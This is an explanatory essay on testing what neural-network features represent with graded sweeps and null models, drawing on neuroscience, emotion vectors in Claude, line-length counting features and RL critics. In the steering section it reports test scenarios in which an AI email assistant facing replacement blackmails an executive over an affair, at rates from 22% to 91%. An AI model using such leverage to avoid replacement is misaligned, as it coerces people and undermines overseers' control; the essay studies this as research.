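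Their simulated neurons were an easier test than a random walk because the correlation in their underlying firing rate falls to about 0.11 after ten trials, while learning takes tens of trials. Shin and colleagues had previously corrected for drift by adding a neuron's three previous spike counts to the regression, which worked on their simulated neurons, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that a similar correction failed on random walks. The wave-shifting tests are more convincing because they preserve the real neuron's slow changes. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain all of the action-value signals.

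The second objection has held up better. Of the neurons that responded to an action value, between 25.8% and 62.5% also followed the sum of the values, depending on the brain area, and 13.2% to 42.9% followed the difference. An action-value neuron should follow both, but only 6.3% to 25% did, although noise would hide some. In five of the eight rat areas, the sum and difference were represented more strongly than the individual values. Shin and colleagues conclude that most areas contain neurons with varying mixtures of these signals. This supports the claim that neural activity carries information about action values, but not the claim that a distinct class of neurons is devoted to them.

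The lesson is to compare a result with a null model that has the same structure as the data. A language model with fixed weights doesn't drift between prompts, so a dose sweep avoids the original problem, though neighbouring doses still tend to produce similar activations. Recordings of a game-playing agent during ordinary play do have the problem, because the agent's score, health and position all change gradually. Pairing the activations from one episode with the quantity from another would show how strong a correlation arises by chance.

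### Number units in untrained networks

Nasr and colleagues trained a network only to recognise objects, then showed it images containing 16 numbers of dots, from 1 to 30. The images came in three styles: dots of random size, dots with a fixed total area and density, and mixed shapes inside an outline of fixed area. They classed a unit as a number unit if it responded to number but not to style. These number units disappeared when Zhang and Wu tested them with more images.

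In this test, as in the one for action values, a failure to detect an effect counts as proof that there is none, so the test gets stricter as images are added. But units that are strongly tuned to number can still pass. Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to name the number of dots, and 68.4% of its units passed. With 100 images per combination, about 60% still did.

Even that network had not learned number in general. Its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2% when the dots varied in size by 50% more than in training. The units' invariance had been tested only on the kinds of picture used in training.

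Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, looked for number units in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, after randomly shuffling the weights within each convolutional layer. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys the structure they gained through training. They showed the shuffled network 1 to 30 dots in three styles and applied the same test. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, made a similar comparison by showing 0 to 4 dots to their object-recognition network before and after training.

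| Study | Dots | Selective units, trained on objects | Selective units, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | 1 to 30 | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| Jang and colleagues | 1 to 30 | not given | 9.58% |
| Nasr and Nieder | 0 to 4 | 10.47% | 16.91% |

In both direct comparisons, the untrained network had more number-selective units than the trained one. Finding such units in a trained network is therefore not evidence that learning to recognise objects gives a network a sense of number.

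Jang and colleagues explain the tuning by random sums of units whose responses rise or fall with number. Suppose one unit's responses to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dots are 0, 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, and another unit has the same values in reverse. Their sum is 1, 1.55, 1.70, 1.55 and 1, which peaks at four dots, although one unit only rises and the other only falls. If the falling unit has three times the weight, the sum is 3, 3.45, 3.40, 2.75 and 1, and the peak moves to two dots. In the shuffled network, the units that preferred small numbers did receive stronger input from falling units. Another abstract from the same meeting reports face-selective units in AlexNet with shuffled weights, so the effect isn't limited to number.

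Nasr and Nieder acknowledge the untrained units but argue that training makes them more like real neurons. In the untrained network, preferences were concentrated at the ends of the range, with 32.6% of selective units preferring an empty picture. In the trained network, 20% preferred an empty picture and a larger share preferred the middle numbers. The average responses also varied far more in the untrained network, with a standard error of 0.35 against 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference in reliability seems the better evidence, because preferences can also cluster at the ends in trained networks. *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing* applied the same kind of test to an item's position in a sequence, and 83% of the selective units in its object-trained network preferred the first or last of five positions.

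To test whether the tuned units mattered, Nasr and Nieder also trained a classifier to name the number of dots from the activity of the trained network's number-selective units, and then silenced the units tuned to zero. The classifier became worse at recognising empty pictures, but silencing the same number of other selective units had no such effect. This shows that the classifier relied on the zero units, which is unsurprising because it had learned only from selective units. It doesn't show that the network used them for anything, because the network had been trained to name objects.

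Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, took a network that could already recognise objects and trained it to name the number of dots from 1 to 9, which raised its accuracy from 13.1% to 99.6%. In its last layer, only 2.9% of the units that had been number-selective before training kept their preferred number, while 17% switched to a different number and 80% stopped being selective. Removing the units that had kept their preference did not reduce accuracy, but removing all the others in that layer reduced it severely. The trained network therefore did not use the number units that existed before training to count.

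Selectivity was also a poor guide to what the trained network used. After training, 86% of the units in the last layer responded to both the number of dots and the style of the picture. A researcher who kept only the units that responded to number alone would have ignored most of a layer that supported almost perfect counting.

A researcher can also run an untrained control for a language model sweep by shuffling the model's weights, building the feature again by the same procedure, and running the same doses. Shuffling removes what the model learned about medicine, so a smooth curve would have to come from the numerals and the architecture. If the trained model's curve were no steeper or more consistent across messages than the shuffled model's, there would be little reason to think it reflects knowledge of overdoses. The control tests only whether training explains the response. The response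 would be real either way, since even a random network can carry a lot of information about its input.

### Place cells without a sense of place

The hippocampus and nearby brain areas contain neurons with striking spatial tuning. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, border cells fire near walls, and head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a certain way. Many neuroscientists think these cells are the basis of an internal map.

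Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for place, border and head-direction cells in networks built to recognise objects. They made a virtual laboratory with a square area for a simulated animal to explore, took 24 views from each of 289 positions, and fed the pictures to the networks one at a time. The networks had no memory of earlier views and no information about movement. Many units still met published criteria for at least one of these cell types, even in networks with random weights, and most of these units met the criteria for more than one.

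Some spatial tuning is to be expected, because almost any unit that responds to what is in the picture will respond similarly at neighbouring positions, where the views look alike. For example, a unit that detects the edge of a cupboard will be active wherever the cupboard is in view at the right distance, and its activity can look like a place field on a map of the room.

Luo, Mok and Love then trained linear decoders to predict position, direction and distance to the nearest wall from the units' activity. Decoders trained on 30% of the positions did far better than chance on the rest, even when the networks themselves were untrained. To find out whether the spatially tuned units were responsible, they removed the most strongly tuned ones and trained new decoders on the remaining units. Performance hardly changed, and removing the same number of randomly chosen units had a similar effect.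 Removing the units with the largest weights in the decoder did more damage, but some spatial information remained even after they removed a large share of them.

The journal eLife's three reviewers disagreed about how much this shows. One found the case against cell types convincing and wondered whether most specialists already accepted it. (That reviewer also asked about grid cells, which fire in a regular grid of places and were missing from the analysis.) The other two thought the conclusions went well beyond the evidence, for several reasons:

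- The walls of the virtual room looked very different from each other, which may have made position unusually easy to read from a single view.
- Spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark. Units that depend on a picture could not.
- The tuning was not much like the brain's. The network's border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a certain angle, while many real border cells don't care which way the animal faces. When visual landmarks rotate, real head-direction cells rotate their preferences together, including cells for directions facing away from the landmark.
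- Decoding position from a large number of weakly tuned units is easy, and is not the same as finding one's way around.
- Neuroscientists' belief that these cells matter also rests on experiments that manipulated the cells directly.

Luo, Mok and Love replied that their model was a null model, not a theory of the brain, so it did not have to reproduce every finding. They defended linear decoders as standard practice in neuroscience and noted that untrained networks supported decoding too. They also planned to vary the room and blur the pictures to match a rodent's eyesight.

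The null model is a good argument against inferring a sense of space from tuning alone, since networks without one passed the same criteria. But as the third reviewer pointed out, showing that a null model exists is only the first step. The next is to show that the brain's cells do no better than the null model, and Luo, Mok and Love did not compare the two quantitatively. The experiments with darkness and rotated landmarks could distinguish the cells from the null model, because they change what the animal sees without changing where it is.

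The removal experiment is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 1,000 units each indicate position with an independent error of 10 cm. Averaging them gives an error of about 0.32 cm. Removing 100 of them raises the error to about 0.33 cm, which would be hard to notice even though all 1,000 had contributed to the average. Success after removal therefore shows that the information is also available elsewhere, but the removed units may still have been used.

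Retraining the decoder also changes what the experiment tests. Nasr and Nieder silenced units without retraining to test whether an existing readout depends on them, whereas the retraining by Luo, Mok and Love tests whether a new readout could work without them. To learn whether a language model relies on a danger feature, a researcher should remove the feature and look at the model's replies, then compare them with its replies after removing a random feature of similar size. Training a decoder to recover the danger from other activations wouldn't show whether the model relies on the feature, because the model may never use those activations to detect danger.

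### Tuned transistors

Nobody understands the brain well enough to check whether a tuning curve shows what a neuron does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to a chip whose workings are known, while it ran a video game. They counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel.

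A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with curves that would look familiar to a vision researcher. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suspect the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. If some stages are brighter than others and also make the chip run different operations, a transistor involved in those operations will seem to follow brightness.

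A graded sweep would deal with that confusion. The researcher could stop the game at one moment, change only the brightness of the next pixel, and let the chip continue. A transistor that merely differed between stages would give a flat curve. The sweep would reveal less about what the remaining transistors do, because components before or after a calculation can also be tuned to the quantity involved. A transistor that only passes the brightness on to the screen would respond to it as reliably as one that helps to compute it.

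## What have graded sweeps found in language models?

Researchers at Anthropic have plotted response curves in Claude models for the dose in a message about painkillers and for the number of characters so far in a line of text. The dose curves come from a true sweep, but several explanations fit them. The evidence for the character count is stronger, even though its curves come from averaging over prose, because the researchers also changed the count inside the network and watched the output change.

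### Making the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, or 205,200 stories in total. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a character's fear had to show in actions, dialogue and physical sensations. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

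Let dₑ be the average for emotion e minus the average across all emotions. These raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral conversations about code, facts and everyday tasks, and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to explain half the variance and removed them from every emotion vector:

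vₑ = dₑ − (u₁ᵀdₑ)u₁ − (u₂ᵀdₑ)u₂ − …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A change along any of them can't affect the projection onto vₑ. If numerals cause much of the variation in neutral conversations, this step would also remove some of the response to numerals. The other half of the variance stays, and Sofroniew and colleagues think some confounds from the stories probably remain. Their main results were similar with and without this step.

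Before running any sweep, the researchers tested the emotion vectors on 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one about a dog's death and one about a break-in. The vector for the implied emotion generally stood out. But the "loving" vector was also active for all 12 messages, including the one about the break-in. The researchers took this as a sign that Claude tends to prepare a caring reply. This matters for the dose sweep because it measures the vectors at the same token.

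### What the dose curves exclude

The study plots the activation of the "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" vectors in six scenarios. In one, "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the Tylenol dose increased to life-threatening levels. In another, "afraid" rose with the number of hours someone had gone without food or drink.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors follow what a message means, not just the words or numbers in it. The claim about words is well supported, because the words don't change along the sweep. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared statements by people who said they were feeling an emotion with statements by people who said they were not. In early layers, the vector for that emotion responded to the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers its response to the denials had dropped almost to zero.

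The part about numbers is harder to establish because a larger number is worse news in both the painkiller and food scenarios, so a feature that responded only to the size of the numeral would rise in both. A template in which larger numbers are good news, such as one about how many months someone's savings will last, would distinguish between a feature that tracks how bad the news is and one that tracks the size of the numeral.

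A comparison across layers gives some evidence that the "terrified" vector wasn't just responding to the numeral. In this version, the sender feels great, has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and wants help getting more. At the digit itself, the vector showed no clear difference between the two doses in early layers. The difference grew in later layers and peaked just before the reply. If the vector responded only to the digit 8, we would expect a difference as soon as the network processed it. The sender's mood doesn't explain the difference either, because the sender is cheerful in both messages. The vector could still have been responding to an unusual dose rather than a dangerous one, since a network needs the same context to recognise either.

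### Danger, bad news or the coming reply?

Even if "afraid" isn't tracking the numeral, it could be tracking the danger to the sender, the need for medical help, bad news in general, or the tone of the reply the model is about to write. All of these rise together in the painkiller sweep.

There is good evidence for the last of them. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the sender's emotion differs from the one the researchers expected in the reply. In one message, the sender has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure it's nothing. They generated the first 20 tokens of each reply and measured the vectors there. Readings at the colon after "Assistant" correlated at 0.87 with readings in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the punctuation mark that ended the sender's message.

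Sofroniew and colleagues also used dialogues to make separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. The two sets were nearly at right angles, and the story vectors were closer to the speaker's set. At the colon, the next speaker is the Assistant. In a summary for general readers, they describe the vectors as tracking Claude's reaction to the scenario, which fits this evidence better than saying they track the danger.

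To test whether "afraid" tracks the danger or the coming reply, a researcher could add "How many grams is that? Answer with a number only" to every message. The danger would still grow with the dose, but the reply would be equally unemotional at every dose. If "afraid" no longer rose with the dose, the original rise would mostly reflect the coming reply. To separate danger from medical urgency, the researcher could sweep a non-medical danger, such as the speed of a car with failed brakes.

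Bad news in general is also a serious alternative explanation. The largest component of variation among the 171 vectors runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounts for 26% of the variance. A rise in "afraid" and a fall in "calm" may therefore be one change measured twice. Suppose the activations move by 0.10 along a single bad-news direction whose cosine similarity is 0.6 with "afraid", 0.5 with "sad" and −0.4 with "calm". The three readings change by 0.06, 0.05 and −0.04, although nothing specific to fear has changed. A more informative test would be whether "afraid" rises much faster than other unpleasant emotions.

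Such a comparison cannot distinguish very similar emotions. *Gemotions*, a replication in Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, reports a cosine similarity of 0.974 between "afraid" and "scared", an angle of about 13 degrees. No realistic sweep could show that a feature responds to one and not the other, so "afraid" is best read as a name for a family of similar emotions.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) found an even more general signal. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that evoke one of eight emotions without using emotion words, along with 96 neutral texts on the same topics. In all six models tested, linear probes told emotional scenes from neutral texts perfectly. Identifying the specific emotion was harder, with scores 1% to 7% lower than on texts with emotion words. Copying activations from a text with emotion words into the processing of a scene without them improved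 the classification, whichever emotion the source text expressed. The copied activations apparently carried a signal that something emotional was happening.

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across all 171 emotions, which would cancel such a signal only if it were equally strong in every emotion. If it were stronger in intense emotions, it could still make "afraid" rise and "calm" fall as the message became more alarming. The curves are good evidence that Claude connects a large dose with alarm before it starts to reply, but much weaker evidence that "afraid" measures danger, or even fear in particular.

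### Steering Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders. From the choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity. (Elo is the rating system that chess players use. On its usual scale, a lead of 212 points means winning about 77% of the time.)

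The researchers also measured the emotion vectors while the model read each activity. The "blissful" vector correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" vector at −0.74. To see whether the vectors also influence the choices, they steered with 35 of them, one at a time, on the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. Across the 35 vectors, the correlation with preference before steering predicted the effect of steering (r = 0.85).

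This is good evidence that the vectors can influence choices, but it isn't a test of the dose sweep. The researchers steered on descriptions of activities, not at the colon after a message about an overdose. The steering was also very strong. They added a vector half as long as the average activation. If the activation starts at right angles to the vector, its cosine similarity afterwards is

0.5 / √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.45

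whereas the readings in the number sweeps stay between about −0.08 and 0.08.

A different experiment used strengths of at most 0.1, which gives a cosine similarity of about 0.10. In this test, an AI email assistant learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector increased the rate, and adding "calm" reduced it. The vectors therefore affect behavior at strengths not far above those in the sweeps, although the researchers steered throughout the transcript and not just at one token. Blackmail didn't always increase with steering strength. A moderate amount of "anger" increased it, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

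*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test with 100 trials per condition. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. All three changes are in the expected direction but small. The largest gap, nine percentage points between adding and subtracting "calm", is a little under two standard errors, so chance is a plausible explanation.

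### The same experiment in Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with the same number of stories and the same cleaning step. Six scenarios and four emotions gave 24 curves. The slope had the expected sign in 19 of them, and the rank correlation between the number and the vector was above 0.7 or below −0.7 in 20.

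Only 19 curves ran the right way, so at least one of those 20 strong trends, and possibly as many as five, ran the wrong way. Counting every strong correlation as a success, whatever its direction, would include these failures.

If all 24 signs were independent coin flips, 19 or more would match about once in 300 tries. But the signs aren't independent, because the four curves in each scenario come from the same activations, and a message that raises "afraid" will usually lower "calm". If the four signs in each scenario always matched or failed together, there would be only six independent results, and even a perfect score would occur by luck once in 64 tries. The result supports the original finding, but less strongly than the count of 24 suggests.

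Hong also plots values from about −1.5 to 2.0 but describes them as cosine similarities, which must lie between −1 and 1. Hong attributes the wide range to the size of Llama's activations, but cosine similarity divides that size out, so the plotted values are probably projections or some rescaled measure. This needn't change whether a curve rises or falls, but the heights can't be compared with Claude's.

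Steering mostly moved preferences in the opposite direction from what was expected, with only three of the 35 emotion vectors moving them as expected. The correlation between a vector's relation to preference and its steering effect was −0.962. Adding the "content" vector lowered the steered activities' scores by 4.6 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector raised them by 0.7.

Hong's explanation is that a positive emotion slightly raises Llama's preference for helpful and engaging activities but lowers it much more for aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones. Of the 32 steered activities, 12 were in those last three categories. If the other 20 each gained 2 points, the 12 would have to lose about 15.6 points each to produce an average of −4.6. In a companion post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong connects the pattern to Llama's safety training.

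A smaller first run supports this account. It used the same model and code but only four categories of activity, leaving out the misaligned and unsafe ones. Adding "grateful" raised the average by 0.5 points in this run, but lowered it by 4.5 in the full run. The emotion vectors in the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.95, so the mix of activities seems to matter a great deal.

It may not be the whole explanation. Hong reports that "content" lowered most activities. Only 16 of the 32 steered activities are in the unpleasant and neutral categories, so if most fell, some of the pleasant ones must have fallen too. Claude's preferences also moved in the expected direction with all eight categories included.

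The effects were also tiny. A lead of 5 Elo points raises the chance of being chosen from 50% to about 50.7%, so a correlation of −0.962 describes a very regular pattern of very small changes. Hong notes that Llama's scores cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the effect of "content" was 46 times smaller than that of "blissful" in Claude, so the narrower range can't explain most of the difference. Hong steered at a single layer and Sofroniew and colleagues at several, which may explain some of the rest.

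The vectors that mostly gave the expected curves in Llama did not steer its preferences in the expected direction. Researchers therefore can't infer which way a vector will steer a behaviour from how it responds to a number in another kind of message.

Other replications add little about the sweep. *Gemotions* doesn't report one, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) focuses on how the vectors relate to each other and leaves their responses to test scenarios for later work.

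### Counting the characters in a line

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have a fixed maximum line width. To predict where a line will break, a language model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains, even though it receives tokens, not characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. They then averaged the value of each feature at each character count, using features from a sparse dictionary with ten million entries. Ten features had smooth curves and large differences between counts.

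Binning text usually allows wording to differ between bins, but rewrapping the lines avoids much of this problem. The line width the researchers chose largely determines whether a word falls 20 or 60 characters into a line, so topic and style should be similar at every character count.

Two other quantities still rise with the number of characters in the line: the number of tokens and the line width. Width rises because a count of 120 can occur only in lines at least that wide, which means seven of the 28 widths. If every width supplied the same number of lines, the average width would be 82.5 characters at a count of 10 and 135 at a count of 120.

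Line width affects some features. In one dictionary, three features were active over about the same range of counts, roughly 20 to 45. One was active at all widths, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. Averaging over widths would have made them look much more alike than they are.

Token count is a less likely explanation because the researchers traced how the network calculates the character count. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between positions, first make a rough estimate from the number of tokens and their typical length. They then raise it if the tokens are long or lower it if they are short. The output of five heads in the first layer explains 93% of the variance in the true count, and the output of 11 heads across the first two layers explains 97%.

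Each of the ten features responds to a limited range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows, much as number neurons respond less precisely to larger numbers. Dictionaries of other sizes produced features with very similar ranges, so the pattern doesn't depend on one dictionary.

The curves also helped the researchers find out what the features do. When they only read passages that activated the features, dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The differences between them became clear only on the rewrapped text. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar hill-shaped curves in other models, and reports that automatic labels for such features often miss their role in counting.

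### Why the count follows a curve

The researchers averaged the network's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these 150 averages, and in those dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. A linear probe still predicts the count very well (R² = 0.985), so a probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the network stores the count along a straight line.

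Many counts are easier to tell apart on a curve than on a straight line. Keeping 150 counts δ apart on a line takes a length of 149δ, so either the largest counts have very long vectors or neighbouring counts are too close together. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all the vectors stay about the same length.

It also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. Suppose the network represents a count c as (cos 2c°, sin 2c°) and a width w as (cos 2w°, sin 2w°). If an attention head rotates the count by 10 degrees and multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, the sum is

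cos(2w° − 2c° − 10°)

which is largest when w − c = 5, or five characters before the limit. With one number each for count and width, the product would just keep rising as either one rose.

The real curve has more dimensions, but the researchers found heads that do something similar. Before the rotation, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After it, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the network combines several heads that respond at different distances.

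### Changing the count inside the network

The researchers tested whether the network uses this curve by setting the activations in the curve's main dimensions to zero. Predictions became much worse only when the next token was a line break. For comparison, the researchers also removed the same number of random dimensions.

They then changed the count directly. In their example, the line has 42 characters so far, the limit is about 50, and the next word is "aluminum" followed by a full stop, which needs ten characters with the space. The word doesn't fit, and the model gives a line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count c:

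new activation = old activation − average at 42 + average at c

The experiment intervened at the last two tokens in three early layers, for a series of values of the count c. Changing only the six main dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The word would fit on the line if the count were 40 or less, which gives a specific prediction to compare with the model's behaviour.

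A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining, this time in a two-dimensional space. Near its end, the network represents that number and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When this boundary was used to rank positions in real text, a position before a line break ranked above a position without one 91% of the time.

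The researchers also found a way to make the model miscount. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but they also attend to the characters "@@", which mark a new section in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it as well, and the model predicted the line break less strongly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely next token, while a few, mainly ones common in code, badly disrupted the prediction. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

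### How far each set of curves supports its claim

The quantity in the counting study is much easier to work with because anyone can count the characters in a line. The researchers could therefore say when the model was wrong and what it should do if the count were different. No one can determine the correct level of "afraid" for 4,000 mg of Tylenol, so Sofroniew and colleagues could predict only that it should be higher than at 1,000 mg. That prediction would be the same whether the feature tracked danger, bad news or an alarmed reply.

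The two studies also changed different things inside the network. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count tests the same quantity as the response curve, in the task where the model uses it. The emotion study's steering shows that the vectors can affect preferences and blackmail, so they are unlikely to be irrelevant by-products, but it doesn't show that the "afraid" vector makes Claude respond to an overdose with concern.

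In the counting experiment, the average activation at a given count can include anything else that differs between counts, such as the typical line width, so substituting one average for another may change more than the count. The evidence is also for the group of dimensions as a whole, not for each of the ten features separately. Still, the substitution, the attention heads and the miscounting all support the same account of how the model breaks lines.

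## What have graded sweeps found in reinforcement learning agents?

Researchers can check the correct value of some quantities in a game, just as they can count the characters in a line. For example, if they think a feature tracks how much reward an agent will still earn, they can edit the game, let the agent play on and add up the reward.

An agent's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions. The value of a state s is the reward the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

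v(s) = the average of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ is the reward on the step after that, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the value. The same reward adds 0.37 if it comes 100 steps later and 0.05 if it comes 300 steps later.

Many agents also have a critic, a network that learns to estimate the value of each state. The critic's estimates help improve the policy during training. Once training ends, the policy chooses actions without them.

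### Editing a game and playing it out

A game's simulator stores the player's position, health and possessions separately, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, made this kind of edit in Atari games. They changed the game's state instead of its pixels, so the game drew each altered picture by its usual rules.

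In one test, Atrey and colleagues ran a graded sweep in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Heat maps of the pixels that most affect an agent's output are often brightest around a gap in the wall, which people had taken to mean that the agent aims for gaps. If so, the bright area should have moved with the gap when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways by various amounts, but the pattern did not carry over to the new positions. They also surveyed 46 claims that other researchers had based on such maps and found that only three had additional or more direct experimental evidence.

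Even an exact edit can change more than the intended quantity. For example, moving the player to another square also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues call such edits "fat-hand" interventions, a term from research on causality.

A simulator can also provide the true value of an edited state. The researcher sets up the state, lets the agent play on from it many times, and averages the total discounted reward. If the total varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1,000 games gives a standard error of about 0.03. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines the value estimate error as the network's estimate minus the true value.

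One study tested agents that play Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid. In one example, the researchers filled in a single line segment before the game began, which left the level slightly closer to completion. The agent then earned about a tenth of its usual reward.

In an invented example, an agent's estimate is 5.0 both before and after such an edit, while the true value falls from 4.9 to 0.5. The edit raises the value estimate error from 0.1 to 4.5, but a researcher who saw only the estimate's flat response curve might think it made no difference. The true value here is the value for this agent, and a better player might have earned as much after the edit as before.

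### The Crafter agent

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited states in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures, and has to eat, drink and sleep. Each of the 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, gives a reward of 1 the first time the player completes it in an episode. The player also receives a reward of 0.1 for gaining health and −0.1 for losing it.

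Naderi and colleagues trained an agent by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that uses a critic. The agent has no memory and reads a symbolic description of its surroundings and possessions. A frozen copy of the agent played 10,000 episodes. The researchers edited states from these episodes and recorded the critic's estimate for each version.

To score the results, they used their knowledge of the game to judge which version should have the highest value, then counted how often the critic's estimates matched. They call this the success rate of an expected ordering. The last column of the table gives the success rate for a critic with random, independent estimates.

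| Test | What varies | Expected result | States | Success | By luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Early or late scene, early or late inventory | Late inventory gives a lower value in both scenes | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% | 25% |
| Diamond | Diamond in view or not, iron pickaxe or not | Highest with both | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron in view or not, stone pickaxe or not | Highest with both | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
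| Plant | Ripe or unripe | Higher when ripe | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | Water in view or not, drink level 0 or 9, health 2 or 9 | Water adds most when drink and health are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
| Food | The same with cows and food level | Cows add most when food and health are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |

All six success rates are far above chance. But every variable in the table has only two levels, so these tests can't show how a response changes between those levels. The one stepwise example starts with an empty inventory and adds wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn. The critic's estimate generally fell, but each step adds a different kind of item, not more of the same one. A sweep of the drink level from 0 to 9, with and without water in view, would be easy to run and would show whether the critic's estimate changes gradually or jumps when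 the agent is about to lose health.

### Why the diamond test includes a pickaxe

If adding a diamond raises the critic's estimate, the critic may only have learned that diamonds tend to appear shortly before a reward. In the game, the player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. A critic that has learned this rule should respond much more to a diamond when the agent has the pickaxe, which can be checked by testing every combination of diamond and pickaxe.

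Here are the estimates of three invented critics:

| Critic | Neither | Diamond only | Pickaxe only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to diamonds | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Adds a bonus for each | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Adding a diamond to a state with a pickaxe raises all three estimates. The expected ordering is a stricter test because the estimate for "both" must be higher than those for each of the other three states. The first critic fails this test because it gives the same estimate with or without the pickaxe.

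The second critic still passes, although a diamond is worth 0.4 to it whether or not the agent can collect it. What distinguishes the third is the interaction,

(both − pickaxe only) − (diamond only − neither)

which is 0 for the first two critics and 1.0 for the third. Naderi and colleagues had all four estimates for every state, so they could have reported the interaction directly.

The ordering is a better test of the rule if a pickaxe normally lowers the estimate, as the researchers expect from the inventory test. A critic that only added a bonus for the diamond and a penalty for the pickaxe would then give "both" a lower value than "diamond only", and would fail. The 95.61% is therefore good evidence for the rule. It isn't conclusive, because the inventory test swapped whole inventories and so doesn't isolate the effect of an iron pickaxe.

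The water and food tests do compare differences in the critic's estimate. With health at 2, water in view added more to the estimate at drink level 0 than at level 9 in 98.47% of states. With no drink left, it added more at health 2 than at health 9 in only 85.63% of states. The results for food were similar (99.82% and 83.53%). The critic therefore responds more consistently to thirst and hunger than to health.

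The diamond states came from the moment just before the agent collected its first diamond, when the reward was one action away. Naderi and colleagues note that the test doesn't cover diamonds the agent has yet to reach. A graded sweep could place the diamond d steps away, where it should add roughly

p(d) × 0.99^(d−1)

to the value, if p(d) is the probability that the agent gets there and collects it. At ten steps the discount takes off only about 9%. Any steeper fall in the critic's estimate should match a fall in how often the agent succeeds, which the researcher can measure by letting it play.

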